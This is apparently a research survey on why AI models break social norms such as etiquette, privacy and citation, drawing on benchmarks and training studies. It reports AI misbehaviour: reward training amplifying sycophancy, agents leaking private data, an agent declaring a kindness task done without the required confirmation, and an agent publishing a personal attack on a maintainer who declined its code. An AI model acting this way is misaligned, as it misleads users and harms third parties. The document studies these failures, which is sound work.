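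The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. No model washed the dishes in any of the 150 trials that called for it. An automatic classifier labeled nearly half of all trials as failures to work out which norm applied. Failures of perception could account for at most about a quarter.

Zhao and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro a written description of the relevant objects and their locations, without stating the norm. Its compliance rose from 21.6% to 67.1%, almost as high as when they stated the norm. The model had evidently learned most of these norms. But a person chose what to include in the descriptions, and mentioning a dirty plate suggests that it matters. The improvement could mean that the model had not detected the plate before, or that it had detected the plate but not treated it as important.

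Dreyfus could have welcomed this result. He thought that a skilled person sees straight away what a situation calls for, without first listing the contents of the room and searching for a rule. The person who wrote the descriptions had supplied this skill. But the researchers also trained a small model on pictures to write similar notes, each pointing out what mattered and suggesting a norm. With these notes, Gemini's compliance rose to 50.2%. This counts against Dreyfus, because the small model had no body and still learned at least some of the skill from pictures, though the test covered only eleven kinds of task in simulated scenes.

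Better vision alone would therefore probably not make models considerate. *NormGym*, which tests models in a simulated café, also suggests this. Li and colleagues gave the models everyone's position both as symbols and in a picture, yet even the best model often broke the hidden norm or failed its errand.

### Tone of voice and taking turns

These image and video tests leave out sound. EgoNormia also reduces each clip to one frame per second, which is enough to show a queue but can easily miss a glance. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that the missing audio limits models on questions that depend on hearing. The low video scores therefore do not measure how well a model would handle a spoken conversation.

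Much of the etiquette of speech concerns timing. People usually begin to answer almost as soon as the other person finishes, so they have to predict the end of a sentence from its grammar and intonation. A pause may mean that someone has finished, is looking for a word or is trying not to cry. A voice assistant might convert speech into text and treat a fixed length of silence as the end of a turn. If Maria paused for that long halfway through a sentence about her late husband, the assistant would interrupt her. Its language model might be able to state that interrupting a bereaved person is rude, but it would receive only half a sentence, with no sign that she was still speaking.

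A fair test would give a model the same conversations as plain transcripts, as transcripts that describe the pauses and changes of tone, and as audio recordings. If the model did as well with the annotated transcripts as with the recordings, it would have lacked information that text can carry. If it did well only with the recordings, the case that models need hearing would be much stronger.

### Why a missing citation is different

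Lacking a sense hardly explains the missing reference to Cohn and Miller. Their paper is text and the borrowed step is a formula, so a mathematician who had never seen or heard a colleague could still have cited it. A missing sense can plausibly explain other lapses, such as a robot standing too close to someone or a voice assistant talking over them.

Being in the room can help people give proper credit. For example, a speaker at a seminar may notice a colleague wince when a slide leaves out a name. But the speaker needs to see the wince only because nobody has mentioned the omission. A model could learn the same thing from an email that pointed it out.

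The condolence note to 300 people is closer to the missing citation than to a visit to Maria's house, because a colleague reading the same notice on a screen would have had no more to see or hear than the assistant did.

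## The view that models get too little social feedback

If a colleague had sent a condolence note to all 300 people, as the assistant did, somebody would probably have mentioned it in the corridor. The colleague would have felt embarrassed and checked address lines carefully from then on. Nothing like this happens to the assistant. Tom may even have liked the warm note and given it a thumbs-up.

On the feedback view, people learn manners because others correct them, stop inviting them, or object when slighted. Developers mostly reward a model for solving the task and for pleasing whoever rates its answers. The person a model slights has no say in either. Models can learn something from sanctions during use, as *NormGym* showed, but only when somebody visibly imposes one. Bad publicity may hurt a company, but it changes the model only if staff turn it into training data.

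### Why a proof earns the same reward without its citations

After the initial training, developers use two main kinds of reward. Where answers are checkable, a program such as Lean decides whether an answer is right. Elsewhere, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, fitted so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

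Further training then makes high-scoring answers more common, while a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the ideal result. The new probability of an answer is proportional to

(old probability) × e^(βr),

where β measures how hard the training pushes.

Suppose a model writes a correct proof with the right citations 10% of the time, a correct proof without them 30% of the time, and a flawed proof 60% of the time. A proof checker gives every correct proof a reward of 1 and every flawed proof 0, so training multiplies the probability of both kinds of correct proof by the same factor. With enough training, the flawed proofs almost disappear, and the model leaves out the citations in 75% of its proofs. It has become far better at mathematics, but a correct proof is still three times as likely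 to lack its citations as to include them.

More generally, Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a habit more common exactly when the habit correlates positively with e^(βr) in the model's earlier answers. Training with a proof checker could therefore encourage citation by accident if reading earlier papers also helped the model find proofs. It could also discourage citation if references took up space the model needed for the argument.

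Human raters can make the problem worse. Suppose one version of a proof credits Cohn and Miller for a step and another presents the step as new. Raters who don't know the literature might find the second more impressive. If they prefer it 60% of the time, the gap in reward is ln 1.5. With β = 5, two versions that started out equally likely end up at odds of 1.5^5, or about 7.6 to 1, against the citation, so the model omits it about 88% of the time. The numbers are invented, but the amplification follows from the formula.

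OpenAI's graders may well have rewarded more than correctness, so this is only a possible explanation of the missing reference in the sphere-packing proof.

In social tasks, rewarding the outcome can also teach bad conduct directly. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sotopia-RL* that a negotiator may get a better deal by saying something misleading, whereas a correct result in mathematics usually requires correct steps.

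### Teaching a model to refuse politely

If models break etiquette because they lack feedback, supplying it should help. Taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness, is a good test because taking polite words literally leads to mistakes. When an Iranian taxi driver says "Be my guest this time," the passenger should insist on paying, and it would be a blunder to thank the driver and get out.

Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, wrote 450 such scenarios based on academic and cultural sources, and native speakers reviewed them. About 70% call for taarof. In the rest it would be out of place, for example when an employee has brought a traditional tea for everyone and refusing it would seem disrespectful. Each model wrote its own reply, and GPT-4 judged whether the reply matched the expected behaviour. GPT-4 agreed with human judgements in 94% of the 50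 cases the researchers checked.

In situations that called for taarof, the five models got 34% to 42% right. Native speakers averaged 81.8%, people who had grown up with Persian as a heritage language 60.0%, and non-Iranians 42.3%. Each group had only 11 members, but the order is what the feedback view would predict. The non-Iranians could presumably learn taarof, but nobody had ever shown disapproval when they accepted a first offer of food.

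The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on material from 345 scenarios and tested it on the other 105. One training method was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good replies. The other was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), in which the model sees good and bad replies to the same situation and learns to favour the good one. They also tried putting 12 examples in the prompt without any training.

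| Llama 3 8B | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| 12 examples in the prompt | 57.6% | not reported |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| DPO | 79.5% | 70.4% |

DPO on only 532 examples brought the model almost to the level of native speakers. Its score also rose slightly in scenarios where taarof was out of place, so it hadn't just learned to refuse everything. But there were only 27 of those scenarios, so the rise amounts to two more correct replies.

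Imitating good replies added about 22 points, while learning from the contrast between good and bad replies added about 42. Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text, scored 40.7% where taarof was expected, slightly below ordinary Llama 3. The extra Persian text evidently did not teach it when to refuse an offer.

Some of the improvement is shallower than the scores suggest. In one test scenario, two friends are buying popcorn at a cinema, and one offers to pay. After DPO, the model insisted on paying because the friend was "a guest in our home". The reply counted as correct because the judge checked only whether it met the expectation. The trained models still missed subtler rules. One played a grandson whose grandfather asked about holiday destinations, and it immediately suggested two places instead of letting his elders speak first.

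The researchers did not split variants of the same scenario between the training and test sets, so the test measured more than memory. But the test scenarios drew on the same types of taarof as the training scenarios, and each called for a single reply. It remains unclear whether a model trained on taarof would do better with another country's customs, or respond appropriately throughout a long exchange of offers and refusals.

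### Feedback on each remark in a conversation

Sotopia-RL covers longer exchanges. It uses Sotopia, a simulated social world where two models play characters with private goals, such as persuading a friend to watch a comedy. A judge model then scores the conversation on seven scales, including how close each character came to its goal and whether the relationship improved.

A score for the whole conversation gives little guidance about which remark helped or hurt. Yu and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, in four steps:

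1. GPT-4o played both characters in 100 scenarios, and the small model learned to imitate these conversations.
2. GPT-4o read each finished conversation and rated how much every remark had contributed to the goal, to the relationship and to learning something new.
3. A reward model learned to predict the average of these ratings from the conversation up to that point.
4. The small model practised, and the reward model scored each remark.

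On the 14 hardest scenarios, training on ratings of each remark helped only when the ratings took into account what happened next. The model trained only by imitation scored 6.76 out of 10 for reaching its goal, and the fully trained model scored 7.81. When GPT-4o rated each remark without seeing what followed, the model trained on those ratings scored 6.69. A remark's effect on people often shows only in how they respond, which is also why newcomers learn so much from reactions such as an awkward silence.

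The gains carried over to other partners. The improvement over the imitation-trained model in reaching the goal ranged from 0.17 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the partner to 1.48 with GPT-4o. There was still an improvement when four other models replaced the judge. GPT-4o rated the fully trained model 0.97 points higher than an earlier method, but people who rated 28 conversations for each method rated it only 0.48 higher.

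Reaching one's goal is not the same as being considerate, though, and Sotopia has separate scales for keeping secrets and following social rules. Training did not reward either. Across all 90 scenarios, the scores moved as follows:

| Scale | Rewarded? | Imitation only | Sotopia-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal (0 to 10) | Yes | 7.80 | 8.57 |
| Relationship (−5 to 5) | Yes | 3.08 | 3.81 |
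| Gaining knowledge (0 to 10) | Yes | 4.56 | 6.00 |
| Keeping secrets (−10 to 0) | No | −0.09 | −0.61 |
| Social rules (−10 to 0) | No | −0.06 | −0.08 |

Training improved everything it rewarded, but secret-keeping got worse. When the researchers gave one of the three rewards double weight, the secrets score fell further, to between −0.74 and −1.31. One likely reason is that the trained model talked about twice as much per turn, which gave it more chances to reveal a secret. The score for social rules was close to perfect from the start, so it had little room to improve.

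As with the proof without citations, a model can become more successful socially, and even better liked, while it gets worse at a courtesy that nobody scores.

### Learning to recover from a blunder

Correction also teaches people what to do after a mistake. For *NormGenesis*, Hong, Choi and Kim (2025) had GPT-4.1 write 10,800 dialogues in English, Chinese and Korean, covering norms such as those for apology, condolence and criticism. In a third of the dialogues someone follows the norm, in another third someone breaks it, and in the rest someone breaks it and then makes amends. The most common way to make amends in English was to explain, apologise and then offer compensation, while in Korean it was to express empathy, then apologise and explain.

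To test the value of this material, Hong and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-4o-mini on a sample of their dialogues and another on NormDial, an older collection without the repair dialogues. Both copies then continued 100 conversations from a separate benchmark in which someone had broken a norm. In blind comparisons, people preferred the first copy 82% of the time.

That is a large margin, but it can't be credited to the repairs alone, because the two collections differ in other ways. For example, GPT-4.1 wrote the newer one, and the researchers had it revise the Chinese and Korean scenarios against good examples. A fair comparison would leave out only the repair dialogues.

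Hong and colleagues also trained models only on dialogues in which people follow the norms, then tested them on everyday conversations from two outside collections. Judges preferred these models to NormDial-trained ones in 71% to 79% of Chinese comparisons and 51% to 65% of English ones. The benefit carried over to new conversations, but in English, judges preferred one model only slightly more than half the time.

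NormGenesis also provides weaker feedback than proponents of the feedback view mean, because the model reads about other people's blunders and is never corrected for its own. Such training might help Tom's assistant apologise gracefully after a complaint, but nobody complained.

*Social Veil* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes Sotopia harder by having one character speak vaguely, get carried away by emotion or follow another culture's style, such as saying "We'll think about it" to mean no. Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.45 out of 5 for mutual understanding without these barriers and 2.45 with a culturally mismatched partner. Telling it to ask clarifying questions raised the lower score to 2.50, and training it on successful conversations with such partners raised it to 2.60.

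This training method was older than Sotopia-RL's, so the result doesn't show how Sotopia-RL's would perform. The researchers also told the difficult characters to obstruct understanding, for instance by withholding confirmation, and didn't measure how well a person would do. Still, practice with the same kind of partner as in the test recovered less than a tenth of what the model had lost.

### What successful training proves

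The taarof experiment shows that a model of Llama 3's design and modest size can learn to behave much as native speakers expect, so nothing in the architecture rules it out. The experiment doesn't show that the model had this ability before the training, just as playing the piano well after taking lessons doesn't show that someone could play before them.

Some evidence suggests that the models had learned more about taarof than their answers showed. All of them did better when the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian. DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o's rose by 33.1 points. Translating a scenario doesn't teach taarof, so these models must already have learned much of it. Llama 3's score rose by only 12.8 points, far less than it gained from DPO, so training probably both brought out some existing knowledge and added more. The effect of the 12 examples in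 the prompt is harder to interpret, because they could have brought out existing knowledge of the custom or taught it to the model.

A successful remedy also does not prove that a lack of feedback caused the original failure. The training examples contained information about Persian customs as well as a verdict on each reply, so the result could also support the context view. DPO's advantage over imitation suggests that the verdicts mattered, but measuring how much would require a further comparison in which the same information is presented as plain description.

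Supporters of the capability view can accept all of these results and still argue that a model lacks normative competence if it needs several hundred marked examples for each new custom, and needs someone else to choose the norm, collect the examples and mark the replies. For them, the relevant test is whether training on some norms helps with others. In *NormGym*, it helped a small model only a little.

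A failure to learn would be just as hard to interpret, because poor examples or too small a model could cause it even if a larger model with better feedback would have learned easily.

### When feedback teaches flattery

A serious objection to giving models more social feedback is that they already receive a great deal of human feedback, and some of it makes their manners worse. Researchers call the result sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users who are wrong.

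Shapira and colleagues measured how far reward models encourage flattery. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. When the researchers generated several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, flattery increased on those questions and decreased on the rest.

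*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that this is unavoidable when raters choose the better of two answers, because they can easily see agreement but not real quality. It concludes that no amount of such data will help and that developers should train models on what to avoid. Communities do teach many norms by showing people what to avoid. But the claim that nothing else can work seems too strong, since the reward models favoured correction on most of the questions. Shapira and colleagues propose a milder remedy, penalising agreement with a false belief just enough to stop training from increasing it. The remedy depends on a reliable way to detect agreement, and they have proved its properties but not yet tested it in training.

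Flattery matters for etiquette because the person being flattered is often the one at fault. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The Decoder recounts one case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up and blamed the park, while the most popular human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. Newer models may flatter less, and a single Reddit commenter may be more lenient than the community's verdict.

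Cheng and colleagues also had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical model. Those who got the flattering one came away about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. In the preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that these people still rated the replies 9% higher in quality, and that the flattering model was less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Training on such ratings would therefore teach a model to leave the other person out of its replies.

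Better raters might not be enough, because flattery can also come from training a model to sound warm. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the replies in 1,617 conversations to be warmer and trained five models to imitate them, without using any ratings. The models' error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and the gap between the warm and original models was widest when the user sounded sad. The warm models were also more likely to agree with false beliefs. Two models trained on cold versions of the same replies did about as well as before, or better. The assistant's note to Maria was also warm, but it still went to the mailing list.

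These findings are evidence against adding more of the usual feedback, but they fit the original complaint that the wrong people give it. Shapira and colleagues suspect that raters who judge answers to their own questions encourage more flattery than independent raters do, though they haven't tested this. For etiquette, one could go further and ask the people affected. Maria could rate condolence notes, and specialists could rate how a proof treats their work. None of the training experiments here used ratings from the people affected.

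A reward for citations would need similar care. If a grader only counted references, a model could score well by citing everyone who might be reading, which would be flattery. The grader would have to check that each reference names the work the idea came from, and penalise those that don't.

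## Whether models know the norms they break

If a model already knows a norm and breaks it anyway, teaching it the norm again may not help much. Researchers have tested for this knowledge by asking models about norms, and a few have then given the model a chance to break the same norm.

### Predicting what people find appropriate

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. In the United States, 555 people rated how appropriate the behaviour was, from 0 to 9. Each person rated 50 scenarios, and each scenario received about 40 ratings. The researchers asked four models to estimate the average rating for each scenario, then compared how far each model's estimates and each person's own ratings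 were from the averages.

| Model | Average error in points | People it outperformed | People it outperformed when limited to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The comparison favours the models, because they predicted the average while people gave their own opinions. Suppose half the raters give an act 2 and the other half give it 8. The average is 5, so every person is 3 points off, and a model that answers 5 is exactly right even though the group has no shared standard. Strimling and colleagues accept that a closer comparison would ask people to predict the average too, but argue that people who rate appropriateness mostly report what they think the shared standard is.

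The models' estimates accounted for 82% to 91% of the variation in the study's average ratings. This shows that they know a great deal about ordinary American norms, but not that they understand etiquette better than nearly everyone.

The models also tended to make the same mistakes. All four overestimated how much people approve of kissing at the movies. All four rated mumbling at the movies below 2, while people rated it 4.0. Strimling and colleagues suggest that films and books show too much kissing in cinemas, and that "mumble" sounds rude in general although it is the least disturbing way to talk during a film. Three of the models also rated reading in church much too low, perhaps because their ratings reflected reading a novel rather than a hymn book.

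Strimling and colleagues think such errors may mark a limit to what a system can learn from patterns in text. But GPT-5 rated reading in church 1.6 points too *high*, so that mistake isn't inevitable. The study also can't show what models learn from text alone, because all four models accept images and went through post-training.

### Whether the test was familiar

The scenarios extend a set that two psychologists, Price and Bouffard, published in 1974, and the models' training data may well have included descriptions of the original study. That could explain only part of their success, because the newer set adds behaviours such as taking a selfie and fiddling with one's phone. The models had probably not memorised the recent ratings, since Claude Sonnet 4 missed the rating for reading in class by 5.7 points.

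Familiarity is a bigger worry with famous tests. Song and colleagues describe how models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini pass many standard tests of inferring what another person believes, but can fail after a simple change to the task. We would expect this if the models had partly learned the tests. Models also did much worse with the invented norms of the debating community and the simulated café, which no training text could have contained.

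Learning a norm from many descriptions of it is different from memorising a test. A model that has read thousands of complaints about phones in cinemas knows that norm much as a person who has only heard about it does. But we can't tell from its answers whether it would find out the norm of a group that nobody had written about.

### Asking a model and then watching it act

Privacy norms are convenient for comparing models' answers with their conduct, because researchers can check whether a message contains something it shouldn't. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that whether sharing information is acceptable depends on the kind of information, whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, and how or on what terms. For example, an assistant that finds a lunch with a recruiter in John's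 calendar shouldn't tell his manager about it, though repeating it would be fine if John had mentioned the lunch in a meeting with the manager.

The experiment worked as follows:

1. The researchers collected 493 norms from US regulations, research on privacy and online participants. At least two of three annotators had to agree that sharing the information would be a breach.
2. GPT-4 helped turn each norm into a short story, and then into a record of an agent that had looked through someone's files and was about to send a message.
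3. Each model read the record and answered whether sending the information to that recipient would be acceptable.
4. Separately, each model read the same record and wrote the message.

| Model | Correct answers | Messages that leaked | Messages that leaked despite an instruction to protect privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.6% | 26.4% | 24.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.8% | 38.3% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.3% | 36.5% | 39.2% |
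| Llama 3 8B | 31.4% | 21.3% | 20.5% |

The correct answer was always "no", so a model could score 100% by objecting to everything. The smallest model in the table had the lowest score on the questions, but it also leaked the least. Some of its messages avoided a leak only because they didn't complete the task, for instance by promising to send the information separately.

*MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), a newer benchmark, fixes the problem with the questions. It has 1,026 pairs of cases, and each pair uses one photograph that was appropriate to share in one case and inappropriate in the other. When GPT-4o saw the agent's record and had to judge whether sharing was acceptable, it was right 88.5% of the time. Its other scores imply that it approved only about 10% of the inappropriate cases. When it had to finish the task itself, it leaked sensitive visual information in 90.4% of the inappropriate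 cases. The paper also cites *Privacy in Action*, a 2025 study that compared models' judgements and behaviour in realistic workflows.

Wang and Zhang made the image important to each task, so a model that withheld it did the task less well. GPT-4o helped create the cases and judged the leaks, so the exact figures are less certain than they look. GPT-5 judged 89.7% of the cases correctly and behaved in a more balanced way than most other models.

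These gaps may arise because a model doesn't notice that a norm applies, rather than because it recognises the norm and ignores it. Someone who asks the model whether it is acceptable to share particular information with a particular recipient has already noticed that a norm might apply. When the model writes a message, it has to notice this itself. Some of the failures do seem to come later, when the model acts. Shao and colleagues found that models sometimes wrote about privacy in their reasoning and then leaked the information anyway.

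### Naming the recipient first

In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 newer agents on 117 tasks in a simulated set of apps, including a messenger, a calendar and a to-do list. Each task had some information the agent should pass on and some it should leave out. On average, the agents leaked something in 67.9% of tasks. The researchers had searched for tasks that made other models leak, so this figure does not estimate how often agents leak in ordinary use.

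Leak rates varied widely between agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro shared everything it should have in 96.6% of tasks but leaked in 98.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8%, but it also refused or avoided 41.9% of the tasks.

One of Goel and Gurevych's remedies comes close to asking the agents about the norms. It required an agent to list the recipient and the norms appropriate for that recipient before writing anything, but did not supply the norms. Across Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the leak rate in attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of tasks in which the agents passed on the required information rose from 63.2% to 86.3%.

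This is good evidence that the models knew many of the norms they had been breaking, since they had to supply the norms themselves. They had mostly failed to recognise that those norms applied. The instruction did hint that some information might be unsuitable, but the hint would have been little help to a model that didn't know what was suitable.

The benchmark sometimes counts debatable cases as leaks. In one task, a user asked the agent to check a to-do list and send Nora a message "with the remaining". Claude Opus 4.7 sent all 12 unfinished items, including errands involving a plumber and a vet. A human assistant might have read the request the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put confidential personnel information about three employees into an update for a colleague, which is much harder to defend.

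### When the instructions state the duty

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent looks after the interests of the person it represents. In one task it arranges a meeting, and it knows how much its user likes each free time. In the other it buys a product. The score is the share of the available benefit that goes to the user. If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, a price of *p* dollars scores

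(100 − p) / (100 − 60),

so paying $95 scores 0.125.

The four models nearly always arranged the meeting or closed the deal, but their purchases scored close to zero and their meetings below 0.5 on average. Microsoft then told them explicitly to consult every available source and push for the best outcome. This raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.21 for meetings and 0.12 for purchases, but hardly changed GPT-4.1's.

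The instructions stated the duty, so not knowing it can't explain the agents' remaining shortfall. Microsoft also scored how carefully the agents worked, for example whether they opened with a favourable offer and conceded only after trying better options. In roughly 90% of purchases, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were reasonably careful but still got a poor deal, which looks more like weak bargaining than disloyalty. GPT-4.1 was neither careful nor successful in 95% of purchases.

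A considerate model can score low on the meeting task. The other person has exactly the opposite preferences, so a compromise could score about 0.5. Microsoft acknowledges that pushing too hard with a senior executive could damage a relationship the user values.

### What the gap means for each view

Proponents of the capability view can't plausibly say that models are ignorant of common American norms, but their view doesn't require it. Their main claim is about working out the norms of a particular group, whereas most of these tests use norms that people have written about at length. They also define normative competence to include acting on a norm, so a model that answers questions about a norm correctly but then breaks it still falls short.

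*PrivacyLens* is hard to reconcile with the view that models break norms for lack of context, because each model had the same record, with no fact missing, when it answered and when it acted. The question did help by indicating which fact mattered, but it did not supply that fact.

*MPCI-Bench* gives little support to the view that models break norms because they lack senses. GPT-4o could see the benchmark's photographs, and it leaked their contents about twice as often as it leaked sensitive text.

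The feedback view fits the gap best. A developer can easily reward completed tasks and correct answers about privacy, but the person whose secret an agent reveals usually has no part in the training. Goel and Gurevych also gave all 15 agents the same information, so the large differences between them must come from the models. Training is a likely cause, though the experiment can't show which part of training mattered. In attribution, too, a model may know that it owes credit and still not give it.

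People also break norms they know. These privacy studies compare models with each other, not with people doing the same tasks, so they don't show whether the gap between knowing a norm and following it is larger in models than in people.

### The thank-you email to Rob Pike

On Christmas Day 2025, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 sent an unsolicited email to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, thanking him for decades of work. Pike was furious and publicly objected to what the AI industry was doing to the planet and to society.

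The agent was part of AI Village, a project in which models pursue open-ended goals with their own computers and email accounts. According to the instruction reproduced in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agents were to do as many acts of kindness as they could in a week, and an act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the agent's steps from its logs. The agent found Pike's address with a trick that reveals the email address attached to a code change. It then wrote the message, checked that its Sent folder had grown from 58 to 59 emails, and declared the act complete without any confirmation from Pike.

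The agent most likely failed to recognise which norm applied. A thank-you letter from an admirer is usually welcome, but a letter from a machine working through a list of famous programmers is closer to spam. The steps Willison published include careful checks of buttons and folders, but no consideration of whether Pike would want the email. The agent may also not have known Pike's opinion of AI. Its instruction pushed it towards sending more emails, and the organisers didn't prohibit unsolicited ones until the next day.

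The record can't show whether the agent already knew the norm it broke, because nobody had asked it beforehand. The agents later wrote a thoughtful guide to kindness based on consent, but only after two other programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, had complained.

It is unclear when the complaints arrived. AI Digest's summary, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote and which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies, puts them at 18:10 on Christmas Day. If they did arrive then, about half an hour before the email to Pike, the agent's conduct would be much worse. But according to the agent's log, it emailed van Rossum at what appears to be 18:28 on the same clock, so the summary's time is probably wrong.

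### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, declined it. The agent responded with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

The maintainers had set this task aside for new human programmers. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that writing up the task took longer than making the change would have, and that they did it so beginners could learn from it. The project also required human involvement in new code contributions.

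The agent therefore made two mistakes. It later promised to do better about reading projects' policies first, so it may have submitted the code because it didn't know this project's policy. But it didn't need to read a policy to know that it shouldn't publish a personal attack on a volunteer.

In its apology, preserved in Longterm Wiki's copy of *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026), the agent called its response personal and unfair and said it should have asked for clarification. Its ability to state the norm afterwards is weak evidence that it would have stated it before the attack, because Shambaugh had already replied by explaining the project's reasons, and the apology gives similar ones.

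The agent's instruction file is better evidence. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it contained an instruction, in cruder words, not to be obnoxious. If the agent was using the published file, the norm was in its context window. But the file also contained instructions to call things out and not to back down when right. The agent may have failed to recognise the post as obnoxious, or it may have followed the more combative instructions anyway.

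A human may also have made the decision instead of the agent. Shambaugh found that the agent published the attack eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which suggests it was running by itself. The anonymous operator later denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance, but in the same statement wrote "I did tell it what to say", probably a slip for "did not". Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent.

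The operator had been switching between models from several companies and did not say which one wrote the post, so researchers can't give that model the same file and ask it whether such a post would be acceptable.

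## Whether a model can tell where its ideas came from

To give proper credit, a model must identify the source of an idea as well as recognize that credit is due. A human author can check notes, a browser history or the papers on the desk to help establish provenance, the record of which sources an idea or passage came from. A model writing from memory usually has no such record, so it can reuse an idea without any sign that it came from someone else.

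### How training loses the source

During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters. The program adjusts the same parameters for an enormous number of documents, and the finished model contains no record of which document caused which adjustment. Mossel (2026) points out in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that current models therefore have no map from a passage they write back to the documents that influenced it, and in general can't reconstruct one.

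Models can still name many sources correctly, because texts often state who had an idea. If thousands of documents mention Gromov alongside sofic groups, a model can learn that connection like any other fact. It has much less to learn from when a step in an argument appears in one specialised paper and few later authors cite the paper for it.

In *The Provenance Problem*, Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways an earlier paper can influence a text written with AI. The user may have given the model the paper, in which case failing to cite it is ordinary carelessness. A search tool may have found it, in which case the source can be traced, and better design or more care could fix the omission. Or the model may have absorbed the paper in training, in which case perhaps nobody can see the connection.

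When a model's answer resembles an earlier work, it may not be clear whether the model borrowed from it. The Bible appears so often in training data that a model can reproduce verses word for word. A well-known paper in a small field probably has some real influence on an answer that resembles it. But Earp and colleagues think a model might have produced the same idea as an obscure article from 1975 even if nobody had written the article.

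### Unconscious plagiarism in people and models

People lose track of sources too. In cryptomnesia, a person reproduces an idea they once came across while sincerely believing it is their own. Earp and colleagues argue that this does two wrongs, even though nobody intends harm, because it gives the author unearned credit and takes credit away from the person who had the idea first.

Cryptomnesia can also happen through a go-between. A senior colleague may give advice based on a paper they read decades ago and have forgotten, and the person who takes the advice may never have heard of the paper. An author who drafts with a model is in much the same position as the person taking the advice. Disclosing the use of AI is only a partial remedy, because readers learn that the author had help but not whose idea it was.

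The comparison with people is imperfect. Someone who reads a paper usually remembers having read it, at least for a while, and may have kept a copy. Ordinary training doesn't record the reading as an event, so a model never has that memory. A model also advises far more people than any colleague could. Earp and colleagues think it makes no sense to blame a model, so some of the responsibility a forgetful colleague would bear falls on nobody.

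Researchers at Google DeepMind encountered this problem when they ran a mathematics agent on 700 Erdős problems that an online database listed as open (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). The agent gave correct solutions to 13 of the problems as Erdős had meant them, but eight of those already had published solutions. The agent had found the earlier solution in five cases. In the other three, it presented a solution of its own, which people later found in the literature.

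Feng and colleagues read the agent's reasoning logs for those three problems and saw no sign that it had copied the published solutions directly. They could not rule out that it had absorbed the solutions in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". The agent could also plausibly have rediscovered the solutions, which they considered simple. One of the three problems was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

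Checking the literature took the team longer than any other step. At one point they counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to five as they and outside experts searched further. Even specialists had trouble finding some of the earlier work. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled one problem, apparently without its authors realising that Erdős had posed it.

### Copied methods in research proposals

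In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) tried to measure how often AI-written research reuses other people's methods without credit. They asked 13 experts in language processing to examine 50 documents. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of them as new proposals on topics the experts knew well. The other 14 were examples that earlier researchers had published to show what such systems could do.

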